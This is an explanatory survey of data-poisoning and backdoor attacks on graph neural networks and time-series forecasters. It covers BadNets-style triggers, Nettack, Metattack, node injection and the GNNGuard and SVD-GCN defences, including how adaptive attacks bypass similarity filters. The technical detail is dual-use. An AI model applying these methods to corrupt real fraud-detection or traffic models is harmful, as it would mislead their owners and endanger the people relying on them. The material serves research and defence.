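# Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks on Graph and Time-Series Models

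## Poisoning, backdoors, graphs and time series: the basic terms

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. In a poisoning attack, an attacker alters part of the training data to make the trained model behave as they want. A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning that trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern, called the trigger, and to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

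Researchers developed both attacks mainly on images and text, but many models learn from other kinds of data, such as graphs and time series. A graph records things and the links between them, such as accounts and payments or atoms and bonds. A time series records measurements in order, such as traffic counts or heart signals. Attacks on such models could do damage outside the laboratory. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BackTime* that several countries already use traffic forecasts to time their traffic lights.

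### Three ways to misread a stop sign

A car might use a classifier to read traffic signs from its camera, and an attacker might want that classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes only the input to the finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites an example by Evtimov and colleagues, who assumed an honestly trained network and designed stickers whose patterns made it misread a stop sign. An evasion attacker cannot change the model, and so has to search for a sticker that works on it.

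Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit" to the training set. The model then learns to misread stop signs in general, with or without stickers. This is effective but hard to hide. Gu and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and colleagues on jointly trained models, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Testing that model on held-back data would probably have revealed the errors.

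A backdoor attack requires the attacker to act both before training and when the model is used. For example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", to the training data. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs. To exploit this, the attacker must later put a yellow sticker on a real stop sign. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists backdoors in its taxonomy of machine learning attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The advantage for the attacker is being able to choose the sticker, including an inconspicuous one.

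In this example the attacker also changed labels. A clean-label attack leaves every training label correct, which suits cases where someone else does the labelling. NIST gives malware as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the file's label comes from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned samples than those that change labels.

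### The image patch attack and how to measure it

Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, before building the yellow-square backdoor. They copied a random fraction of the training images, put a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a new label and added them to the training set. That corner is always dark in the originals, so the trigger could not appear by accident. The target label is the digit the attacker wants the model to output, and the poisoning rate is the share of training samples the attacker alters. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. A higher rate made the trigger more reliable but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

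A backdoor attack is measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, and by clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. With the single-pixel trigger, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The backdoored models missed the target label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor, so a buyer who tests only on clean images is unlikely to detect the backdoor.

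The traffic-sign model, trained on a set of 8,612 images, gave less perfect numbers. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note:

| Trigger | Stop signs read as speed limits (ASR) | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
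| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Overall clean accuracy barely changes for two of the triggers, which is the usual evidence that a backdoor is stealthy. But the average hides some damage. The last column shows that the bomb trigger lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs by 12 points, and an owner who checked each class separately might have asked why. A trigger also worked outside the data set. When the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

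Papers differ slightly in how they calculate ASR. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses all triggered test samples, while *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) excludes test inputs that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, the ASR for a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would be 10% by the first method and zero by the second, so a low ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which method a paper used.

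### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A model receives it as two tables. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the row's node to the column's node and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, listing that node's attributes.

A graph neural network, or GNN, computes a representation of each node (a list of numbers) from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It does so by repeating one step, message passing, in which every node collects its neighbours' current representations and combines them with its own. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write the step as

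$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $l$ steps, which starts as the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\phi$ combines representations, for instance by taking their mean or maximum. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the model learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero.

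For example, suppose the nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ are bank accounts, with payments linking $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. The rows of $A$ for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are then (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Each node's only feature is its number of past fraud complaints, which is 0 for $a$, 3 for $b$ and 9 for $c$. Let $\phi$ be the mean of a node and its neighbours, and set $W$ to 1. No number is negative, so $\sigma$ changes nothing. After one step, the value is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 at $a$, (0 + 3 + 9)/3 = 4 at $b$, and (3 + 9)/2 = 6 at $c$. A second step repeats the averaging on these values.

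| Account | Start | After one step | After two steps | After two steps, with the edge $b$–$c$ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| $b$ | 3 | 4 | 3.83 | 1.5 |
| $c$ | 9 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

If the model flags every account that ends above 2, it flags $a$, which has no complaints, because of an account two payments away. Deleting the edge between $b$ and $c$ stops the model from flagging $a$, even though $a$ and its own payments are unchanged. With $K$ steps, a node influences nodes up to $K$ edges away.

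Real models differ in the details. The graph convolutional network, a standard design, replaces the mean with a weighted sum. It divides what node $u$ sends to node $v$ by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are each node's number of edges plus one. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) used this design in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* to make the general point that message passing couples all the nodes together. This coupling is useful because connected nodes tend to be alike (homophily), so a node's neighbours are usually good evidence about the node.

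GNNs do three main kinds of classification. In node classification, the model gets one large graph with labels on some of the nodes and labels the rest. In graph classification, it gets many separate graphs and gives each a single label. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) mentions fraud detection as a use of node classification and malware detection as a use of graph classification. In link classification, the model combines the representations of two nodes to decide whether an edge joins them, or what kind of edge it is. The coupling between samples is a problem for node and link classification, but not for graph classification, where each sample is a separate graph and no messages pass between them.

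Evasion and poisoning are also harder to tell apart in node classification. In the usual set-up, called transductive, the test nodes are already in the graph during training and lack only their labels. Anyone who alters a test node therefore also alters the training data, as Zügner and colleagues note. The distinction is clearer in an inductive set-up, where the trained model labels the nodes of a graph that was not used in training.

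*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) lists added nodes, small subgraphs and changes to features as possible graph triggers. A poisoned node is an existing training node to which the attacker has attached a trigger, and a trigger node is part of the trigger itself. The poisoning rate can be well under 1%. In the experiments of *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, the attacker poisoned 10 of the 2,708 nodes in the Cora data set and 565 of about 169,000 in another.

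It is also hard to spot problems in a large graph by looking at it, as Zügner and colleagues observe. Labels are no easier to check. Yang and colleagues argue in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* that a node's features and edges seldom reveal its true class, whereas anyone can see that a picture of a stop sign should not be labelled "speed limit".

### Time series, channels and windows

A time series is a table with one row per time step and one column per variable. Each variable, such as the readings of one sensor, is called a channel. A series with one channel is univariate, and a series with several is multivariate.

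In time-series classification, the model gives a whole recording one label, such as a diagnosis for a heart trace. Jiang and colleagues set the task up as a collection of independent, labelled recordings, just like a collection of labelled photographs. ASR and clean accuracy are defined the same way as for images.

Forecasting works differently. There is typically one long series, and the model has to predict how it continues. To get training examples out of it, the modeller slides a window along the series. Each window has a history part of length $L_{in}$, which the model receives, and a future part of length $L_{out}$, which it must predict. For a series $X$ with $T$ time steps, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, define the training set as

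$$\mathcal{D} = \{(X[t-L_{in}:t],\ X[t:t+L_{out}]) \ : \ L_{in} \le t \le T-L_{out}\}$$

where a slice $X[i:j]$ runs from step $i$ up to, but not including, step $j$. With ten readings, a history of four and a future of two, the first window uses readings 1–4 to predict 5–6, the second uses 2–5 to predict 6–7, and the fifth and last uses 5–8 to predict 9–10. The windows overlap heavily. Nguyen and colleagues set both lengths to 12 in their main experiments, so a reading from the middle of the series appears in 24 different windows, in half of them as history and in the other half as future. One altered reading alters all 24, and a window's edge can cut a longer trigger in two.

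A forecasting model outputs numbers, so the attacker chooses a target pattern instead of a target label. The pattern is a sequence of future values that the model should predict when the trigger appears in its input. The attacker writes the trigger, followed by the pattern, into the training series, and sets separate poisoning rates for time steps and channels. Nguyen and colleagues follow the *BackTime* settings of 3% for time steps and 30% for channels.

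Success also needs a new measure, usually the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the gap between the forecast and some reference. A low MAE means that the forecaster is good on clean inputs, where the reference is what really happened, and that the attack works on triggered inputs, where the reference is the attacker's target pattern. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the BackTime attack on a traffic data set without any defence, the models' MAE was 17.6 against the real traffic on clean inputs and 14.2 against the attacker's pattern on triggered ones.

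It is less clear for time series than for graphs whether a person could spot the tampering. Lin and colleagues think a person could not, because reading a series takes specialised knowledge (of finance, say, for stock prices), and they measure stealth with anomaly detectors instead of human judgement. Jiang and colleagues point out that a series has far fewer values than an image, which makes a fixed pattern more noticeable. The two views are compatible, because a crude spike is easy to see in a plot, but most people could not tell whether a gentle bump in a sensor reading belongs there.

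### Four assumptions that come from images

Most backdoor defences began as defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers, according to NIST. How well they transfer is a matter of some disagreement. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) rules out applying them directly to graphs, on the ground that they cannot capture which node connects to which. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* is milder and calls the transfer difficult and often ineffective. Many of these defences use one or more of four assumptions, all of which hold roughly for images:

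1. Samples are independent. A defender can score one picture, or throw it out, and the others stay as they were.
2. A person can see that a sample looks wrong. This was true of the yellow square with the false label. It is less true of fainter triggers and of clean-label attacks.
3. The output is a discrete label. Neural Cleanse, an early detector, works out for each class the smallest pattern that would push any image into that class, and treats an abnormally small one as the sign of a backdoor. It needs a list of classes to go through.
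4. The whole sample is either poisoned or clean. A filter can then sort the training set into samples to keep and samples to drop.

Graphs violate the second assumption, and node and link classification also violate the first. Time series only partly satisfy the second. Forecasting also violates the other three because its windows overlap, its output is a sequence of numbers, and an attacker can poison a few channels of a window while leaving the rest clean.

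## Poisoning a graph by changing its edges

An attacker can poison a graph without a trigger by adding or deleting edges before a model trains on it, so that the trained model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack aims at one chosen node, and an untargeted attack at as many nodes as possible. Zügner and colleagues give the example of adding fake friendships to a social network. Changing edges requires permission to change existing records. Lan and Yuan (2026) point out in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* that an attacker without this permission can add new nodes instead.

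### How two edges can move a threshold

A model might use one step of message passing, in which each node averages its own value with those of its neighbours. It then separates two classes with a threshold halfway between the averages of its two labelled nodes. If the class A node has an average of +1 and the class B node has an average of −1, the threshold is 0, and a test node with an average of 0.2 falls in class A.

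The B node and its only neighbour both have a value of −1. Before training, the attacker adds edges from the B node to two unlabelled A-type nodes, each with a value of +1. The B node's average becomes (−1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0, and the threshold moves to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The test node now falls in class B, although its own value and edges have not changed.

The error comes entirely from training. If the model had learned its threshold on the clean graph and kept it, the test node would have stayed in class A despite the two new edges. The choice of edges also matters, because linking the B node to two more nodes at −1 or deleting its only edge would have left its average at −1. The B node was easy to attack because it had so few neighbours. With nine neighbours at −1 instead of one, the same two edges would have raised its average only to −0.67 and the threshold only to 0.17, and the test node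 would have stayed in class A.

### The two-level problem

In a real graph the attacker has to find the most damaging edges among millions of candidates, and the damage depends on what the victim learns afterwards. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{atk}(f_{\theta^*}(G')) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}(f_{\theta}(G'))$$

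In the inner problem, on the right, the victim finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the training labels on the poisoned graph $G'$. In the outer problem, the attacker searches $\Phi(G)$, the set of graphs within the budget, for the one whose trained model has the lowest attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$, which falls as the model makes more mistakes.

An attacker cannot try every possible set of edge changes. Cora-ML, a graph of papers linked by citations, has 2,810 nodes and so about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. There are nearly eight trillion ways to change just two of those pairs, and testing each one would require training a model. The attacker also cannot make small, gradual adjustments, the usual way to optimise a neural network, because an edge is either present or absent.

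### Nettack: one target at a time

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the inner problem by training only once. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, on the clean graph. The surrogate is a graph convolutional network (GCN) with two steps of message passing and no non-linear function between them. A node's class scores are its row of $S^2XW$, where $S$ is the adjacency matrix weighted as in the GCN, $X$ is the feature matrix and $W$ is the matrix of learned weights.

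With $W$ held fixed, the attacker can calculate exactly how adding or deleting any one edge would change the target's scores. Nettack makes the change that most raises the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the target's current class, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out. It can alter node features in the same way. The real model then trains on the altered graph, which tests whether changes chosen with $W$ fixed still work.

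Nettack's budget was the target's number of edges plus two. For a paper with three citation links, that means five changes. This is a tiny part of a graph with 7,981 edges, but it is enough to delete all of the paper's links and add two false ones. Nettack also had to preserve the degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on) closely enough to pass a strict statistical test. Zügner and Günnemann later found that this rule did little to limit the damage from their own attack, so monitoring the degree distribution is unlikely to protect a defender much.

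In each run, Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly, then retrained a GCN on each poisoned graph. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly. Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges from the target to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
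| Nettack, changing only five of the target's neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack, changing the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The attack in the third row is possible only with linked data, because the attacker never modifies the target itself. It worked, but on all three graphs it did less damage than attaching random edges directly to the target.

These results depend partly on how many changes the attacker can make. Nettack succeeded even against targets with more than 100 edges, but it could make more than 100 changes to do so. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments and allowed one to five changes per target, however many edges it had. On the nodes with the most edges, the attacks caused errors only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. Ngo and colleagues argue that the usual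 choice of 40 targets, copied from the Nettack paper, includes too few of these nodes and makes attacks look stronger than they are.

In the rerun, Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks on three homophilous graphs, but the second worst on two graphs whose connected nodes tend to be unlike. With a single change per target on the homophilous graphs, it caused errors on 27.8% of targets when the model was already trained and on 32.5% when the model was trained on the altered graph. Most of its effect therefore comes from changing the target's neighbourhood, and retraining adds a little.

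### Metattack: the whole test set

Zügner and Günnemann's own attack, Metattack, is untargeted and takes the inner problem into account. It uses the fact that training is a series of small steps, each of which depends on the graph:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{train}(f_{\theta_t}(G))$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker trains a surrogate for 100 such steps, measures the final loss, and backpropagates through all 100 steps to every entry of the adjacency matrix. The resulting meta-gradient estimates how much a small change in each entry would alter the loss *after training*. For a missing edge, a positive value means that adding the edge should raise the loss. For an existing edge, the sign is reversed because the edge can only be deleted. Metattack flips the entry with the highest resulting score, retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats.

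The attacker also needs to know which predictions count as errors, but the test labels are hidden. In the strongest version of Metattack, the surrogate predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, and the attacker uses these predictions in place of the true labels.

With a budget of 5% of the edges (about 400 changes on Cora-ML), Metattack raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. After the attack, the GCN on Citeseer did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the edges. A variant that needs less computation takes the gradient only at the end of training and ignores how the edges shaped the weights. It raised the error rate on Cora-ML to only 17.2%, so nearly all of Metattack's damage there depended on tracking how the edges affect training.

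Another experiment showed that the damage was in the weights. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, then tested weights learned on the clean graph and weights learned on the poisoned graph on both graphs. The clean-graph weights gave 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one. The poisoned-graph weights classified only about half of the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. As with the moved threshold, cleaning the graph after training would not help unless the owner then retrained the model.

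*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) extends the method to models that predict missing edges.

### Unlike neighbours, and defences that look for them

Zügner and Günnemann sorted Metattack's changes on Cora-ML by type:

| Change | Nodes of the same class | Nodes of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

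Homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be similar, explains the pattern. An edge to a node of another class gives the GNN misleading information, while an edge to a similar node mostly adds information it already has. The attacker also has more edges to choose from when adding than when deleting, because most nodes have few edges but could be connected to thousands of other nodes.

But joining unlike nodes only partly explains Metattack's damage. A baseline called DICE uses the true labels to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them. With the same 5% budget, it raised the error rate on Cora-ML only to 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's added edges with ordinary ones by distance, centrality and degree, but found no clear difference and did not determine why the added edges were so destructive.

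Early defences used the pattern anyway. Before training starts, Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge between two nodes whose Jaccard similarity is too low. This similarity is the number of features the nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two abstracts use 30 different words each and share 3, their similarity is 3/57, or about 0.05, and a citation between them looks suspicious. GNNGuard applies a similar filter inside the model, at each step of message passing. Some backdoor defences also drop edges to cut off a trigger.

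SVD-GCN relies on the graph's structure instead of its features. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the few strongest patterns of connection. The approximation preserves a large group of densely linked papers but mostly removes a stray link between two groups. The method came from the observation that Nettack's changes fall disproportionately in the part of the matrix that the approximation discards.

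These filters also remove genuine edges between unlike nodes. On Chameleon, one of the two graphs without homophily in Ngo and colleagues' tests, GNNGuard deleted every edge. No attack on the edges could succeed after that, but the model was no longer using the graph.

### Attackers who know the defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, argue that almost nobody had tested these defences against an attacker who knows about them. The usual test was to choose edges that damage an ordinary GCN and then give the same edges to the defended model. A filter built to catch the edges Nettack chooses will do well on such a test when Nettack is the attack used.

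To measure the difference, they sorted 49 published defences by method and picked seven to attack, including Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GNNGuard. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they could not have used the results to pick the weakest, and they tuned each defence's settings in its favour. They designed a separate attack for each defence, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model, its parameters, the data and the defence. They tested evasion and poisoning attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer, targeting both single nodes and the whole test set.

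The study measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, it counted only the area above the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph, since below that accuracy the owner would do better to discard the edges. Compared with the usual tests, the tailored attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. When the attacks targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

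An attack can get past Jaccard-GCN by considering only edges between nodes similar enough to pass its filter, and a first working version took about half an hour to develop. The attack on SVD-GCN took three days, because the approximation makes the gradients too unstable to use. To search for edges, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation with a weight for each candidate edge that measures how well the edge fits the patterns SVD-GCN keeps. The resulting attack favoured links to well-connected nodes. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 24%. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, which makes sense because a filter that removes false edges cannot restore missing ones.

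Two of the seven defences, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, kept some of their advantage in some settings. GRAND trains on many randomly altered copies of the node features. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average in message passing with something closer to a median, which a few extreme neighbours cannot shift much. These results do not prove that either defence is safe, because a stronger attack may exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues also acknowledge that real attackers are unlikely to know everything about a model, so the older tests still have some practical relevance.

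Ngo and colleagues' study comes closest to a reply. They agree that careless testing has misled the field, but they studied a situation in which neither attacker nor defender knows the other's method, and they excluded attacks built to defeat a particular defence. GNNGuard did very well in that situation. When Nettack poisoned one edge per target on Cora, GNNGuard misclassified 7% of targets, compared with 33% for an undefended GCN. They also optimised one attack, PR-BCD, directly against the defended models, and it did only marginally better or worse than the ordinary version.

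That is some evidence that knowing the defence does not automatically help an attacker. It does not answer the criticism, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rework their attack for each defence rather than simply aim a standard attack at the defended model. Together, the two studies suggest that similarity filters stop attackers who are unaware of them, as long as the graph is homophilous, but offer little protection against attackers who know how the filter works.

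Ngo and colleagues' results also cast doubt on some of the attacks. A nearly random baseline, which picks edges by simple rules about degree and features, caused the most errors in 18 of 45 poisoning tests against defended models. On a graph of 169,343 papers, only that baseline and two other attacks finished within the 120-hour limit, and Nettack did not.

### Adding a language model

A newer idea is to give the GNN better node features. In many graphs, each node comes with text, such as a paper's abstract, which the classic benchmarks reduce to word counts or similar simple statistics. A language model can turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures more of its meaning. If the features are more informative, false neighbours may do less harm.

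In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 models, combining each of eight ways of producing features from language models with each of three types of GNN. They attacked the edges of four graphs with six methods, including Nettack, Metattack and DICE. The attacker could see the graph, the texts and some of the labels but knew nothing about the victim's model.

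The table shows the accuracy of a GCN after Metattack changed 20% of the edges and, in brackets, the share of its clean accuracy that it lost. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to explain each text, then encodes the text and explanation with a smaller model. E5-Large is a small language model that encodes the text directly, and LLaMA-2 is a larger one.

| Node features | Cora | Pubmed | Ogbn-products | Tape-arxiv23 |
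|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text statistics | 74.6% (7.9%) | 74.1% (14.0%) | 63.8% (3.3%) | 51.0% (11.6%) |
| TAPE | 78.0% (4.6%) | 84.9% (8.8%) | 84.3% (1.8%) | 71.3% (4.2%) |
| E5-Large | 80.6% (4.5%) | 84.7% (9.0%) | 83.2% (2.0%) | 70.0% (4.2%) |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.4% (5.2%) | 73.1% (16.9%) | 81.8% (2.3%) | 64.8% (9.4%) |

Accuracy alone exaggerates the benefit. On Ogbn-products, a network of products that people buy together, TAPE was already 20 points ahead before the attack. The relative loss is a fairer measure of robustness, and TAPE and E5-Large roughly halved it in several cases. LLaMA-2 on Pubmed, a network of medical papers, did worse than the simple features on both measures. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from the information from its neighbours, was the most robust of the three GNNs. Ngo and colleagues also found it the hardest of four undefended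 designs to attack.

The language models may already have seen the answers. Cora and Pubmed are old public data sets, and a model trained on text about their papers may have memorised the topics, which changing the edges would not affect. Ma and colleagues therefore included Tape-arxiv23, a citation network of computer science papers from 2023 onwards. The advantage of language-model features was less consistent there. When Nettack made five changes per target against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, accuracy fell by a larger share with six of the eight kinds of language-model features than with the simple features. It fell by a smaller share only with TAPE and E5-Large.

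This control is also weaker for three of the eight feature sources (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Linq-Embed-Mistral and ModernBert), which date from 2024, so their training text could include the papers meant to be new to them. The two strongest sources, E5-Large and TAPE, don't have this problem. E5-Large appeared in 2022, and Ma and colleagues give September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff of the GPT-3.5 model behind TAPE.

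In a second control, Ma and colleagues leaked answers deliberately by fine-tuning E5-Large on training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data came from the test set. They then ran the three untargeted attacks on Tape-arxiv23. More leakage raised accuracy but hardly changed the relative loss, and the advantage over simple features remained without leakage. Leakage therefore does not explain the gain in robustness for E5-Large, and probably does not for TAPE. Ma and colleagues credit language models in general, but a test of one model cannot support that broad a claim, especially given the mixed results for the other six.

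They also returned to the similarity filter, this time deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar language-model embeddings. After Metattack on Pubmed, the filter raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above its 93.1% on the clean graph. On Cora it made almost no difference. The attacks in these tests did not take the filter into account. The filter works on the same principle as Jaccard-GCN, which Mujkanovic and colleagues bypassed in half an hour.

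## Poisoning a graph by adding nodes

In node injection, an attacker adds new nodes, with features and edges of their choice, without changing the existing nodes and edges. This is often more realistic than changing existing edges. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* that to change the links between Facebook users, an attacker would have to break into their accounts or the company's database, or persuade the users to make the changes. But anyone can open a new account. The attacker still has to link the new node to existing ones, and how easy that is depends on the graph. In a citation graph, a new paper can cite any older paper, while on Facebook another user has to accept the friend request.

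### The enlarged graph

Suppose an attacker adds $s$ nodes to a graph of $n$ nodes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, where the injected node serves as a trigger, write the new adjacency and feature matrices as

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ F \end{pmatrix}$$

$B$ records the edges among the new nodes, $C$ the edges between new and old nodes, and $F$ the new nodes' features. The attacker chooses these three blocks but cannot change $A$ or $X$. Many attacks set $B$ to zero, so the new nodes have no edges to each other.

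For example, take four nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4, with the values 1, 1, −1 and −3. The attacker adds a fifth node with the value −3 and links it to node 1. Then $B = (0)$, $C = (1\ 0\ 0\ 0)$, $F = (-3)$, and

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0&1\\ 1&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\1\\-1\\-3\\-3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a trained model averages each node's value with those of its neighbours and puts the node in class A if the average is above 0. Node 1 and its only neighbour both have the value 1, so node 1's average is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If an attacker adds a neighbour with the value −3, the average falls to (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33 and node 1's class changes. This is evasion because the model's threshold does not change.

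The new node's features matter as much as its edge. A new node with a feature value of −1 would have lowered node 1's average only to 0.33.

Attack papers therefore limit what an attacker may add. The standard limits are on the number of new nodes and the number of edges each can have (its degree). *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also requires every new feature value to lie between the smallest and largest values in the original feature matrix. The −3 above meets this requirement because node 4 already has that value.

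*Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives each new node as many edges as the average existing node has. Sun and colleagues use the same average to set the total number of edges, and increase the number of nodes by 1% to 10%. On Cora-ML, a 1% increase means 28 new nodes with about 160 edges in total. Attacks on single targets often use the smallest possible budget, one new node with one edge. Lan and Yuan also cap the number of non-zero features.

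### Injection before and after training

Most published injection attacks are evasion attacks, but papers sometimes describe them as poisoning. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) presents a poisoning attack and describes an earlier method, G-NIA, as poisoning too. But *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced G-NIA, calls it an evasion attack.

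The label matters because an attack that succeeds at one may fail at the other. A model trained on the enlarged graph might learn bad weights from the new nodes, or it might learn to predict well despite them.

NIPA, by Sun and colleagues, is an early, untargeted poisoning attack that gives the new nodes false labels as well as edges. The attacker trains a program by reinforcement learning, in which actions that bring rewards become more likely. At each step the program picks a new node, links it to another node, and sets the first node's label. The reward is +1 if a simulated classifier trained on the resulting graph makes more mistakes than before, and −1 otherwise. The program stops when it reaches the limit on added edges.

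Choosing the new node, the second node and the label one after another keeps the search manageable. With 28 new nodes on Cora-ML, there are about 556,000 combinations of the three, but only 2,873 options in total if the program makes each choice separately.

Sun and colleagues measured the accuracy of a GCN after each attack. The percentages in the column headings give the number of new nodes relative to the original graph.

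| Data set | No attack | NIPA, 1% | Random edges and labels, 10% | NIPA with random labels, 10% | NIPA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 77.3% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Cora-ML | 85.4% | 79.0% | 75.6% | 72.1% | 69.8% |
| Pubmed | 85.6% | 82.4% | 77.0% | 70.4% | 69.0% |

The new nodes were present only during training, so the damage came through the learned weights. Choosing the edges well increased the damage more than choosing the labels well, which added only one or two points.

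Sun and colleagues also compared the poisoned graphs with the originals and found them similar. With 10% more nodes, for instance, the number of triangles in Cora-ML rose from 1,558 to 1,612. But these checks covered only the graph's structure. NIPA gives each new node the average features of the graph plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the features are zeros and ones that record which words a paper contains, noise of that size would stand out.

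NIPA does much worse as an evasion attack. In *JANUS*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) used it to add one node with one edge per target to graphs that a trained GCN then classified. The GCN's error rate on Cora rose only from 19.1% to 19.7%. A likely reason is that NIPA's false labels have no effect after training. The small budget cannot fully explain the result, because other attacks did far more damage with it.

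### Stronger, but easier to spot?

Chen and colleagues argue that injection is stronger than edge editing because the attacker can choose features freely, and that this freedom also makes the attack easier to detect. Their argument and experiments concern evasion.

The argument starts from an edge that an edge-editing attacker would add between nodes $u$ and $v$. An injecting attacker can instead link a new node $w$ to both, and choose its features so that the model's output for $u$ is the same as with the false edge. The attacker can then adjust the features to do more damage. So the best injection attack is at least as harmful as the best edge-editing attack with the same budget.

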